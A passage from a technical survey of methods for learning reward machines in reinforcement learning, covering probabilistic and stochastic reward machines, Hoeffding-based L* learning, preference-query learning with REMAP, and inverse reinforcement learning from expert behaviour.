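JIRP did better in its own paper. On an office grid of the same size and with the same slip probability, it converged within 150,000 steps, averaged over four tasks. But the tasks were different, the episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and JIRP used RPNI, a faster approximate learner, instead of the solver. Longer episodes might have helped JIRP-SAT in Office 1. With only 200 steps per episode, it may rarely have encountered a, b, a, c in the right order, and it cannot search for informative sequences.

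The failure of LRM-QRM is also hard to interpret. As Velasquez and colleagues describe it, LRM looks for the machine that best predicts the agent's future observations. This objective suits partially observable environments. In these grids, the agent's position predicts its next observation better than its progress through the task does, so tracking that progress may have done little to improve LRM's predictions.

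Xu and colleagues also argue that AFRAI-RL must outperform several other methods, including deep Q-learning, because two versions of JIRP had already done so. But they tested only one of these versions, JIRP-SAT, and the earlier comparisons were on other tasks.

The experiments also do not show how much the query automaton contributes. None of the baselines uses L\*, so AFRAI-RL's advantage could come from active learning in general. Separating the two effects would require running L\* with an agent that answers queries by ordinary exploration, as Gaon and Brafman's does. Xu and colleagues do not report how many queries the agent answered or how many it gave up on.

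The step counts suggest that the agent rarely gave up on a query. Every episode in the pseudocode runs to its full length, so 190,000 steps on the hammer task amount to 475 episodes, and 170,000 steps on the spear task to 425. The agent rejects a sequence only after 500 unsuccessful episodes, so an average run on either task would have converged before any query reached that limit. At most two queries could have reached it in Office 1, and at most ten in Office 3. If these totals include the episodes spent on membership queries, which is unclear from the paper, the agent must have settled almost all its queries by producing the sequence, finding a contradiction or looking up an old trace. Correcting wrong negative answers would then have mattered very little in these experiments.

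## Probabilistic reward machines: queries when the reward is random

AFRAI-RL works only if a label sequence always earns the same rewards. Suppose the office coffee machine makes weak coffee 10% of the time, and people refuse weak coffee. The agent sees the label c either way, so the sequence co earns 1 on about nine deliveries in ten and 0 on the rest. An ordinary reward machine can't output both rewards for the same sequence, and a cell in L\*'s observation table can hold only one.

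If the learner keeps the first answer it gets, its errors lead to more errors. Picking up coffee again changes nothing, so the histories c, cc, ccc, ... should have equal rows. But each cell in column o comes from a separate delivery, and the chance that ten such cells all contain a 1 is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The rest of the time, the rows differ and L\* adds a state that the true machine doesn't have. That state adds more rows to the table, with the same risk of error.

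*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general weakness of active learners, which cannot recover once the same input has produced two different outputs. The paper deals with noise and with systems that change during learning. In the office, however, the randomness is part of the task. An agent deciding whether to fetch coffee needs to know how often people refuse it, so the learner has to estimate probabilities.

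### A machine for weak coffee

*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper et al., 2022) introduces a machine that can represent such rewards. The same six researchers posted a first version in July 2021, with Velasquez as first author. The March 2022 revision appeared online with "Processes" instead of "Signals" in the title.

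A *probabilistic reward machine* has states, a start state and labels as before, but its transitions are random:

- $\tau(u,\ell,u')$ is the probability that label $\ell$ takes the machine from state $u$ to state $u'$;
- $\rho(u,\ell,u')$ is the reward for that transition, from a finite set of rewards.

In their office example, the agent must fetch one coffee and take it to the office, and certain forbidden cells end the task without a reward. At the pickup, the label c moves the machine to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 and to a "weak coffee" state with probability 0.1, with a reward of 0 in both cases. Delivering good coffee to the office gives a reward of 1, and delivering weak coffee gives 0.

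This describes the task correctly, but an agent cannot use it to keep track of the state, because nothing it observes at the pickup shows which coffee it got. Another machine gives the same rewards with the same probabilities and makes the random choice at the delivery:

| State | c | o |
|---|---|---|
| start | coffee, 0 | start, 0 |
| coffee | coffee, 0 | accepted, 1 (probability 0.9) or refused, 0 (probability 0.1) |
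| accepted | accepted, 0 | accepted, 0 |
| refused | refused, 0 | refused, 0 |

Here the label and the reward together always determine the next state. Dohmen and colleagues call such a machine *reward-deterministic*, meaning that if a label can lead from one state to two different states, the two transitions have different rewards. The last two states behave identically, but the machine needs both because the definition allows only one reward for each combination of state, label and next state.

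The first version of the paper could not express the second machine, because in that version the reward depended only on the current state and the label, and only the next state was random.

### Frequencies in place of rewards

The learning algorithm comes largely from *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019), which shows how to learn models of systems that respond to inputs with random outputs. Its example is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a button press, produces coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise resets. The paper first assumes a teacher who knows the exact probability of every output, and shows that Angluin's proofs carry over. It then replaces this teacher with repeated tests. Dohmen and colleagues apply the algorithm with labels as the inputs and rewards as the outputs.

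Each cell of the new table counts how often each reward followed a sequence. After 1,000 samples per cell, part of the table for the office might look like this:

| Row | c | o |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0: 1,000 times | 0: 1,000 times |
| (c,0) | 0: 1,000 times | 0: 97 times; 1: 903 times |
| (c,0), (c,0) | 0: 1,000 times | 0: 108 times; 1: 892 times |

The rows are sequences of label-reward pairs, not labels alone as in the first version, because the next state may depend on which reward the agent received. This can make sampling slow, since an agent can choose where to go but not which reward it gets. One coffee delivery in ten is refused, so collecting 1,000 samples after a refusal takes about 10,000 deliveries.

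### The Hoeffding test

The last two rows of the table differ slightly, although both histories lead to the same state. The learner needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be due to chance. Tappler and colleagues base their rule on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability.

Suppose the learner has $N$ samples for one sequence and $N'$ for another, and a particular reward makes up a fraction $f$ of the first and $f'$ of the second. The sequences are *statistically different* if, for at least one reward,

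$$|f - f'| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{C}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N'}}\right).$$

The parameter $C$ controls how strict the test is. Dohmen and colleagues recommend $C = 1/M^3$, where $M$ is the total number of samples so far.

With $M = 100{,}000$, $\ln(2/C)$ is about 35.2 and the first square root is about 4.197. If both sequences have $N$ samples, the right-hand side is $8.394/\sqrt{N}$. A difference of 0.1 between the two frequencies exceeds this only if $\sqrt{N}$ is greater than 83.94, so the learner needs 7,047 samples of each sequence to detect it.

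That sample count is for an observed difference of 0.1. If the true probabilities differ by 0.1, the observed difference will be smaller than that about half the time. Tappler and colleagues' convergence argument requires the true difference to be at least twice the right-hand side, which takes four times as many samples, or about 28,200 of each sequence. Large differences take far fewer samples to detect. For example, the frequencies for the states with and without coffee are 0.9 and 0, and 87 samples of each are enough to tell them apart.

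The test needs so many samples because it almost never raises a false alarm. For each reward, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $2C$, or $2 \times 10^{-15}$. This probability falls so fast as $M$ grows that the expected number of false alarms stays finite even if the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $M$, so with probability 1 the false alarms eventually stop. This helps with the proof, but Tappler and colleagues got better results in their experiments with $C$ fixed at 0.05. Detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes only 738 samples of each sequence.

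Dohmen and colleagues' printed definition contains a slip. Under it, two sequences are different if *either* both have at least one sample *or* the inequality holds, which would make any two observed sequences different. Tappler and colleagues require both conditions, as did the first version of Dohmen and colleagues' paper.

### Why compatible rows do not form neat groups

Two rows are *compatible* if the test finds no difference in any column. In ordinary L\*, equal rows fall into groups automatically, because if row A equals row B and row B equals row C, then A equals C. Compatible rows may not form such groups. Suppose three histories A, B and C have 7,047 samples each, and o earned 1 in 80%, 88% and 96% of them. A and B differ by 0.08, as do B and C, and the test does not separate either pair. A and C differ by 0.16, so the test separates them. Compatibility is therefore not an equivalence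 relation, and the rows alone do not determine the states.

Tappler and colleagues group the rows by choosing *representatives*. They rank each upper row by the number of samples for its one-label extensions. The highest-ranked row becomes the first representative, and every row compatible with it joins its group. They repeat this with the remaining rows until every row has a group. Each representative is a state of the hypothesis. If B has the most samples, all three histories end up in one state. If A has the most, A and B share a state and C becomes a second one.

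Dohmen and colleagues use a shorter formula, in which each row's representative is the highest-ranked row compatible with it. This does not always have the same effect. If A ranks above B and B above C, and B is compatible with both but A and C are incompatible, then A represents B and B represents C. A and B both become states, although the test does not distinguish them.

With finite samples, the limit of $n-1$ counterexamples does not hold, because new data can change the ranks, merge two states or split one. Tappler and colleagues prove only that the groups eventually become correct as the number of samples grows.

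Compatibility is also weak evidence that two histories lead to the same state. A row without any samples is compatible with every other row.

### Collecting the samples

To answer a membership query, the agent trains on the query automaton from AFRAI-RL for a fixed number of episodes and adds the rewards from every episode to the table. In the first version, the agent stopped early if it had collected enough samples of the queried sequence.

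When the table is closed and consistent in terms of compatible rows, the learner builds a hypothesis and estimates each transition probability from the frequencies. Transitions with too few samples lead to a sink state. The agent then runs Q-learning on the product of the environment and the hypothesis. A trace is a counterexample if it is impossible under the hypothesis or if it leads to the sink, so a transition with too little data prompts further queries. The algorithm stops if a set number of episodes produces no counterexample.

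This search can miss errors that concern only probabilities. Suppose the agent may deliver many coffees, and the coffee machine makes weak coffee 10% of the time before the first delivery and 50% afterwards. Every trace is possible under a hypothesis with a single probability of 30%, so no trace counts as a counterexample. Tappler and colleagues guard against this with a second check, which applies the Hoeffding test to all stored traces to find frequencies inconsistent with the hypothesis. The pseudocode of Dohmen and colleagues has no such check.

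### Three theorems

Theorem 1 says that the product MDP still reproduces the original rewards when the machine's transitions are random. The probability of moving from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ becomes

$$p(s'|s,a)\;\tau\bigl(u, L(s,a,s'), u'\bigr).$$

The proof assumes a reward-deterministic machine.

If a probabilistic reward machine with $k$ states produces the rewards and episodes have at least $k^2+1$ steps, the hypotheses almost surely converge to an equivalent machine (Theorem 2). If some label sequences are unattainable, they converge to a machine that is correct on the attainable ones. Dohmen and colleagues take most of the proof from Tappler and colleagues, whose tests choose inputs at random. To imitate this, Dohmen and colleagues keep the learning rate very low at the start of each query, so that the agent explores almost randomly.

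The proof has other gaps besides the missing check on probabilities. The minimum of $k^2+1$ steps is based on the number of pairs of machine states and does not account for where the agent is in the environment. For the four-state office machine, the minimum is 17 steps, so if the coffee is 20 steps away, the agent never reaches it in a 17-step episode.

The theorem also requires a finite reward-deterministic machine to exist, because the algorithm cannot learn any other kind. Suppose hot coffee goes cold with probability 0.1 each time the agent walks through a door, and only hot coffee earns a reward. Three states describe this: no coffee, hot coffee and cold coffee. But after $n$ doors, delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 with probability $0.9^n$, which is different for every $n$. A reward-deterministic machine would therefore need a separate state for each number of doors, and infinitely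 many states if episodes have no length limit.

One could avoid probabilistic machines by moving the randomness into the environment and using an ordinary reward machine. In Theorem 3, Dohmen and colleagues start with an environment with $m$ states and a reward-deterministic machine with $n$ states, and construct a new environment with $mn$ states and an ordinary machine with $O(2^n)$ states. They write in their introduction that an exponential blow-up is "required", but the theorem gives only an upper bound and does not rule out a smaller machine.

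The construction also seems to fail on the office example. The new environment keeps the old labels, so the ordinary machine reads co whether the coffee is good or weak, and it can output only one reward for that sequence. If the labels revealed the outcome of each random choice, the ordinary machine would need no more than $n$ states, so there would be no blow-up.

### What the experiments found

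Dohmen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical and report only a small evaluation. In the office, the environment used the five-state machine that sets the quality at the pickup. The algorithm learned the four-state machine that sets it at the delivery, with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. On this and other small problems, it took less than a minute on a laptop. The running time grew exponentially with the number of machine states and linearly with the number of transitions. They do not report how many environment steps the agent needed or compare the algorithm with other methods.

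The results depended heavily on the type of label. When the labels described the agent's own actions, the agent could produce any label at any time, and a larger environment hardly affected the results. When the labels depended on places and some became rare, the algorithm had trouble learning the correct machine. Dohmen and colleagues attribute this to the test, which cannot distinguish two sequences if one has no data. The learner therefore cannot separate unattainable sequences from those the agent hasn't produced yet. They suggest adding an oracle that identifies which label sequences are possible.

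Tappler and colleagues' experiments are larger, but they correspond to the easier case because their learner can always choose the next input. In one test, a robot moves across a grid with different kinds of ground and sometimes slips, and the learner has to recover a model with 35 states. Even with free choice of inputs, the learner needed 391,530 traces with 3.1 million outputs to find all 35, which took about two minutes. IoAlergia, a passive learner, found 21 states from a similar amount of randomly generated data. With the best choice of moves, the true probability of reaching the goal within 11 steps is 0.962. The L\* model gave 0.965 and the IoAlergia model gave 0.231.

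### Stochastic reward machines

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022; extended version posted in 2025) instead uses a *stochastic reward machine*. Its transitions are deterministic, but each combination of state and label has a probability distribution over rewards. In the main example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum, and sells the metal at a market where prices vary.

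Their algorithm makes no membership queries. It collects traces while the agent learns to earn reward, and it needs to know in advance a bound $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can lie from the middle of its range. A trace is a counterexample if one of its rewards is more than $\epsilon$ from the value that the hypothesis predicts. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It tries to fit all counterexamples so far by changing the predicted rewards and leaving the transitions as they are.
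2. If that fails, it gives a constraint solver the task of finding a machine with one state that predicts every reward in the counterexamples to within $\epsilon$. If there is none, it tries two states, then three, and so on.
3. It re-estimates each predicted reward from all the traces that fit the new machine.

Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic reward machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy, so the agent only needs to get the expected rewards right.

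They compared this algorithm with JIRP, which ignores noise, and with a baseline that replays each counterexample several times and averages the rewards. On the mining task, their algorithm reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline did with 20 replays, while JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. On a farming task, the labels record every detail of a transition, so the agent rarely saw the same trajectory twice. The baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples of each trajectory, but their algorithm learned an optimal policy because its constraint solver needed no repeats. A learner that compares frequencies would presumably have the same trouble as the baseline, although nobody seems to have run the two approaches on the same task.

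The constraint solver can also miss differences between reward distributions. In the weak-coffee task, a delivery earns 0 or 1, so $\epsilon$ is 0.5. A one-state machine that always predicts 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible reward, so the algorithm never finds a counterexample and never learns that the reward depends on coffee. The convergence theorem of Corazza and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same mean whenever one interval of width $2\epsilon$ covers both their ranges.

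The two kinds of machine also differ in what they can represent at all:

| Reward | Probabilistic reward machine | Stochastic reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Each coffee is weak with probability 0.1 | yes | yes, but the constraint-based algorithm cannot learn it |
| A sale earns any amount between 0.9 and 1.1 | no, because the set of rewards must be finite | yes |
| With probability 0.1, every coffee in the episode is weak | yes | no |
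| Coffee may go cold at each door | yes, but the L\*-based algorithm cannot learn it | no, because it would need infinitely many states |

In the third case, after one refused delivery, the agent knows that all later ones will fail too. A stochastic reward machine cannot represent this, because its state depends only on the labels. A probabilistic one can, because it can move to a different state after a refusal. However, Theorem 2 does not cover this case, since Dohmen and colleagues define the reward function so that rewards at different steps are independent once the labels are fixed. Under that definition, a stochastic reward machine can represent everything their algorithm can learn, without needing more states.

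*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a machine with both random transitions and a reward distribution for each state and label.

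## Learning from comparisons between sequences instead of reward values

All the learners described so far receive rewards as numbers. When the reward depends on a person's judgement, that person may find it easier to say which of two sequences is better than to score either one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces L\*'s membership queries with such comparisons. The latest version appeared in 2025 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification.

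The REMAP algorithm makes *preference queries*. The learner names two label sequences, and the teacher says which is better or that they are equal. The teacher judges each sequence only by the reward on its last label. The learner doesn't see these rewards, but it knows from the start which numbers can occur as rewards.

### Variables in place of rewards

REMAP learns a Moore machine, in which the reward belongs to the state entered instead of the transition. Any reward machine can be converted into this form, though it may need more states. The office machine grows from three states to four because its start state needs two copies, one for returning after a delivery, which earns 1, and one for staying there, which earns 0.

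The observation table starts with a single column for the empty suffix $\varepsilon$, so the cell in row $s$ stands for the last reward on $s$ itself. The empty sequence counts as earning 0. The learner then works as follows:

1. It puts a new variable into every empty cell and makes preference queries until it knows the order of all the sequences in the table.
2. If two sequences are equal, it merges their variables into one. It stores the other answers as inequalities.
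3. It checks whether the table is closed and consistent, comparing variables where L\* would compare rewards. If it has to add a row or a column, it returns to the first step.
4. It passes the inequalities and the list of possible rewards to a constraint solver, which picks a number for each remaining variable.
5. It submits the resulting machine in an equivalence query.

Without merging variables, no two rows would ever be equal, so the table could never become closed. After merging, the table has at most as many variables as there are possible rewards.

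### The first steps on the office machine

For the office machine, the possible rewards are 0 and 1. The first table has the rows $\varepsilon$, m, c and o, with the variables $v_1$ to $v_4$. The teacher answers that all four sequences have equal rewards, so the learner replaces every variable with $v_1$. The table is then closed and consistent, and the hypothesis has one state with the reward $v_1$.

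So far, $v_1$ could be either 0 or 1. Suppose the solver picks 1. The teacher rejects the machine "always 1" and returns, for example, the sequence m with its reward, 0. This establishes that $v_1 = 0$, so the learner proposes "always 0". This time the teacher returns mco with its reward, 1.

The learner adds the prefixes of mco as rows and asks for more comparisons. The teacher ranks mco above all the other sequences in the table, which are equal to one another. Two variables remain, $x$ for the ordinary sequences and $y$ for mco, with $x < y$. As in ordinary L\*, the table is inconsistent, and the learner repairs it by adding the suffixes o and co. The upper part then looks like this:

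| Row | $\varepsilon$ | o | co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | start |
| m | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ | has mail |
| mc | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | has both |
| mco | $y$ | $x$ | $x$ | just delivered |

Every lower row matches one of these four, so the learner can determine all the states and transitions without the values of $x$ and $y$. The teacher's feedback has already established that $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the third equivalence query succeeds. Converting the result back to a reward machine merges "start" and "just delivered" into one state again.

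The complete table contains 31 different sequences, so a version of L\* that filled the same table would make 31 membership queries. REMAP needs at least 30 comparisons, because with fewer, some group of sequences would never be compared with any sequence outside it.

### Why the teacher has to reveal some rewards

Comparisons show only the order of the rewards. If the learner had no list of possible rewards, it could replace 0 and 1 with 0 and 5, or any other increasing pair, and its rewards would still agree with every answer.

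The list of possible rewards limits which values the learner can assign to the levels it has seen. The treasure map of Rens and colleagues has six possible rewards: 0, 10, 70, 80, 95 and 180. If the learner has seen three different levels, it can match them to the list in 20 ways. Once it has seen all six, only one way is left, so the comparisons determine the values. This works only if the machine uses every number on the list. If the list had a seventh number that the machine never used, seven ways would remain even after the learner had seen all six levels.

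The exact numbers matter because an agent adds up rewards. In the treasure map, a hunt with a guide earns 5 points more than one with equipment. If the learner replaced 95 with 85, the order of the six rewards would stay the same, but the hunt with a guide would seem to earn 5 points less than the one with equipment. An agent using this machine would buy equipment instead. So a machine can reproduce all the teacher's comparisons and still lead to the wrong policy.

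Hsiung and colleagues solve this problem by having the teacher add feedback to each counterexample. They distinguish several strengths:

- *strong feedback* gives the true reward of the counterexample, such as "mco earns 1";
- *weak feedback* says only that the predicted reward is wrong, such as "mco does not earn 0";
- feedback of intermediate strength names a set of rewards that contains the true one.

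With six possible rewards, strong feedback rules out five values for the variable, while weak feedback rules out one. The paper's guarantees assume strong feedback, so the teacher still has to state rewards, but only for counterexamples.

### Guarantees with exact equivalence queries

If the teacher answers consistently and checks hypotheses exactly, REMAP always finds the smallest correct Moore machine. All hypotheses the solver can build from one table have the same states and transitions and differ only in their rewards. Any other machine that fits the teacher's answers must have more states.

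The proof that REMAP terminates shows that each counterexample increases at least one of two quantities, the number of states in the hypothesis and the number of reward values that the learner knows for certain. If the solver gave a variable the wrong value, the feedback can correct it. If all the values in the table were already right, the next hypothesis must have more states, as in ordinary L\*.

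Let $n$ be the number of states in the smallest correct Moore machine and $R$ the number of possible rewards. REMAP then makes at most

$$n + R - 1$$

equivalence queries. Ordinary L\* makes at most $n$, including the last, successful one, so the missing reward values cost at most $R-1$ extra. For the office machine the limit is five, and the run above took three.

If $k$ is the number of labels and $\ell$ the length of the longest counterexample, the table contains at most

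$$\bigl(n + \ell(n+R-1)\bigr)(1+k)\,n$$

different sequences. This gives 304 for the office machine, compared with the actual 31. REMAP sorts new sequences with randomised quicksort and merges them into the list it has already sorted, so Hsiung and colleagues state the number of preference queries as $O(\ell n^2 \ln(\ell n^2))$. That expression treats $k$ and $R$ as constants, although the table grows in proportion to $k$.

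### Guarantees with sampled equivalence queries

A teacher that can compare sequences may not have a reward machine to check a hypothesis against. In the sampled version of this check, the teacher draws random sequences and looks for one on which the hypothesis predicts the wrong reward. If it finds none, it accepts the hypothesis.

With enough samples for each equivalence query, REMAP has a PAC guarantee for sequences drawn the same way as those samples. The guarantee gives little assurance about sequences that are rare in the samples, even if a trained agent would produce them constantly.

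The sampled check also weakens the case for using comparisons. To test a hypothesis on a sequence, the teacher must know whether the predicted reward is correct, and to give strong feedback it must know the true reward. Answering a membership query takes the same knowledge. If the teacher tests 100 sequences before accepting a machine for the office, it has judged 100 rewards, while L\* could have filled the whole table with 31 rewards. A person who can only compare sequences couldn't carry out this check.

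A check based on comparisons would test whether the hypothesis ranks pairs of sequences correctly. Hsiung and colleagues define this weaker form of equivalence but don't use it. This check would suit such a person better, but it would accept the treasure-map machine with 85 in place of 95.

### Fourteen reward machines

The experiments use 14 tasks from earlier work on reward machines, four in the office grid and ten in a crafting grid similar to Minecraft. One office task, for example, is to bring paper to the desk without hitting obstacles.

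The original machines stop in terminal states, so Hsiung and colleagues added a "halt" state for everything that happens afterwards. Six of the crafting machines were also ambiguous because they allow the agent to do a and b in either order but do not specify a single next state if both happen in the same step. An extra state for this case makes them deterministic.

REMAP learned each machine 100 times. With exact equivalence queries, it found the correct machine in every run. With sampled queries, it sometimes stopped too early, but the share of correct machines approached 100% on all tasks as the teacher tested more sequences per query. A machine counted as correct if it made no mistakes on a test set, which had about 35,000 sequences for the simpler tasks and up to 24.6 million for the harder ones.

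The teacher's samples averaged five labels in length, and each label was equally likely at every step. On the office machine with its three labels, about 5.7% of such sequences end in a reward. A teacher that tests 25 of them would accept "always 0" about 23% of the time, but with 100 tests the chance falls to 0.3%.

The experiments also measured how much reward an agent loses by training with a learned machine instead of the true one. The agents trained with Q-learning and CRM for 200,000 steps in the office and 2 million in the crafting grid. The average loss per step went to zero as the number of samples increased.

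### How many comparisons it took

Hsiung and colleagues present the query counts as plots instead of totals for each task. With exact equivalence queries, the number of preference queries closely follows the curve

$$0.2114\,N\ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of different sequences in the final table. The formula gives about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences and 19,500 for 10,000. An L\*-style learner would need exactly $N$ membership queries for the same table, so comparisons cost roughly one and a half to two times as many queries at these sizes. The curve can't hold for tables of fewer than about 100 sequences, where it falls below the minimum of $N-1$ comparisons.

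Many of these extra comparisons seem avoidable. The number of possible rewards is fixed, so the learner could keep one example sequence for each reward and use binary search to find which example has the same reward as a new sequence. Once every reward has appeared, this takes one comparison per sequence if there are two or three possible rewards, and at most two if there are six. The number of comparisons per sequence would then stop growing with the size of the table.

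The number of sequences $N$ generally grows with the number of labels, the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. With a sampling teacher, $N$ varied from run to run because the teacher found different counterexamples each time. Sampling also led to considerably more preference queries than exact checking.

REMAP always needed the right number of states to finish, but it sometimes made fewer equivalence queries than the limit because the solver can guess a reward correctly before the teacher reveals it. The same was true in a separate test on sequence classifiers with 3 to 14 states.

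### A teacher that knows the machine

The teacher in all these experiments was a program with access to the true reward machine. To answer a preference query, it ran both sequences through the machine and compared the last outputs. The results therefore show that REMAP's table and solver work when the answers are perfect, but the experiments did not test whether people can give such answers. No agent had to produce the sequences in an environment, so the learner could ask about any sequence of labels, including ones that no agent could produce.

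A person would sometimes make mistakes, and a single one can stop the learner. If the teacher wrongly says that mco and m are equal, the learner merges $x$ and $y$ everywhere in the table. The earlier answer $x < y$ then becomes $x < x$, which no number satisfies, so the solver can't produce a hypothesis. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work, along with more realistic preferences and weaker feedback.

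The rule for comparing sequences is also unnatural. The sequences mco and mcom both contain one successful delivery, but the teacher must prefer mco because the last label of mcom earns no reward. A person watching both runs would more likely compare what the agent achieved overall.

The same researchers take up this problem in a follow-up. Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, call REMAP's preference model "simplistic" and introduce Quintic, an algorithm that can learn from comparisons of total or discounted reward. Such answers are harder to use. Suppose the teacher says that mcom and mcco have the same total, and write $r(s)$ for the last reward on $s$. The rewards on m and mc cancel, which leaves

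$$r(\text{mco}) + r(\text{mcom}) = r(\text{mcc}) + r(\text{mcco}).$$

The equation is true, since both sides are 1, but the learner can't tell from it which of the four rewards are equal. So REMAP's method of merging variables as soon as it finds an equality no longer works. Quintic has to try possible equalities and backtrack when one leads to a contradiction. It still finds the smallest correct automaton, but Hsiung and colleagues note that the complete search takes a lot of computation.

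*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner choose between asking for a label and asking for a comparison. Hsiung and colleagues point out that this method takes the cost of each query into account, but assumes a fixed set of possible automata and guarantees a correct result only with some probability. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) studies the passive version, in which the learner gets a fixed set of comparisons and can't ask for more.

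In *PALS*, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues drop the assumption that the source of preferences is correct at the start. Their extension of L\* learns a game policy rather than a reward machine. When a proposed policy violates a safety rule, the algorithm also corrects the preference oracle, so later comparisons take the violation into account.

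## Querying an expert's behaviour when no reward is visible

The teacher in Hsiung and colleagues' work never scores a membership query, but it still reveals some rewards. Sometimes nobody can state any rewards, and the learner can only watch or question an expert who knows how to do the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the study of how to work out a reward from behaviour.

Behaviour alone never determines the reward completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem on this: even perfect knowledge of an expert's policy fixes the reward only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state. If $\Phi(u)$ is the potential of machine state $u$, the rewards

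$$\rho'(u,\ell) = \rho(u,\ell) + \gamma\,\Phi(\delta(u,\ell)) - \Phi(u)$$

lead to the same behaviour as $\rho$. Take the office machine with a discount factor of 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 1 for $u_2$ and 0 for the other states. The new machine pays 0.9 for picking up the coffee, charges 0.1 for every further step before the delivery, and pays nothing for the delivery itself. After discounting, each round is worth exactly as much as before, so an expert would act the same way under either machine.

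### Memarian and colleagues: L\* with a demonstrator

In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) keep L\* and have a demonstrator answer its membership queries. Each query is a sequence of subgoals, such as mail, coffee, office. The demonstrator tries to carry out the sequence in the environment and answers yes or no depending on whether the environment reports success. The learner finds out which sequences complete the task without receiving numerical rewards.

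L\* uses these answers to build an automaton that tracks progress. The method then combines the automaton with the environment, as in a product MDP, and learns a reward for each pair of environment and automaton states. It uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. A neural network represents the reward, and training adjusts the network until the demonstrations become likely.

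The automaton records what counts as finishing the task but not how to cross the building, which the demonstrations show. Without the automaton, the demonstrations would seem contradictory, because the expert leaves the same corridor cell in different directions at different stages of a round.

For an equivalence query, the learner trains a policy on the learned reward and accepts the automaton if the policy completes the task in a large enough share of attempts. Otherwise it needs a counterexample, and L\* continues. This tests the policy rather than the automaton, so an automaton that ignores the mail would pass with a perfect score in the corridor where coffee always comes after mail.

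Memarian and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, where it did significantly better than several IRL baselines. Some of that advantage may come from extra information, since ordinary IRL learns from demonstrations alone and this method also gets an answer to every query. L\* queried dozens of sequences even for the small office machine, and here the demonstrator has to attempt each one. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, reduce this work by having a language model answer the membership queries from a description of the task.

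### Telling machine states apart by what the expert does

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Mohamad Louai Shehab, Antoine Aspeel and Necmiye Ozay, April 2026) does without a success signal too. The learner has a model of the environment, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and the expert's *history policy* $\pi_h(a|s,\tau)$, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ after the sequence of states $\tau$. It sees no rewards or labels, only which cells the expert has visited. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, solves the easier problem in which the learner knows the labels.

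The expert knows the reward machine and always knows its current state $u$. It maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, which gives the policy

$$\pi(a|s,u) = \frac{e^{q(s,u,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(s,u,a')/\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and $q$ includes future bonuses. Only one policy is optimal in this sense, so the expert never has to break ties arbitrarily.

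The method relies on the fact that the expert's choice depends on the history only through the machine state. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must have led the machine to different states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a *negative example*. It plays the same role as apartness in L#, except that the evidence is a difference in behaviour rather than reward.

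An expert's behaviour can reveal a difference between two states earlier than rewards do. In the office machine, L\* needed the column co to separate the start state from the state after m. An expert plans ahead, so it turns towards the coffee machine as soon as it has the mail.

If the expert acts the same way after two histories, the reward machine may still be in different states, so the learner draws no conclusion from the match.

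### From negative examples to SAT constraints

Suppose that cell 1 is a corridor that connects the mail room (cell 2), the coffee machine (cell 3) and the office (cell 4). The learner sees only the numbers. After the history 1, 2, 1 the expert tends to head for cell 3, and after 1, 3, 1 it tends to head for cell 2. If $L(k)$ is the unknown label of cell $k$, the machine must end in different states after reading

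$$L(1), L(2), L(1) \quad\text{and}\quad L(1), L(3), L(1).$$

This rules out every single-state machine. It also shows that cells 2 and 3 have different labels, because otherwise the machine would read the same sequence twice.

The learner gives such conditions to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values satisfying a set of logical constraints. One group of variables records whether label $p$ takes the machine from state $i$ to state $j$, and another records whether cell $k$ has label $p$. Further constraints require each cell to have exactly one label and each label to lead from each state to exactly one next state.

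To express a negative example, let $M_k$ be the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is 1 if visiting cell $k$ moves the machine from state $i$ to state $j$. If the machine starts in state 1, the vector

$$v_\tau = M_{k_t} \cdots M_{k_2} M_{k_1} (1, 0, \dots, 0)^\top$$

has a single 1, which marks the state after the history $\tau = k_1, \dots, k_t$. Each negative example adds the constraint $v_\tau \neq v_{\tau'}$.

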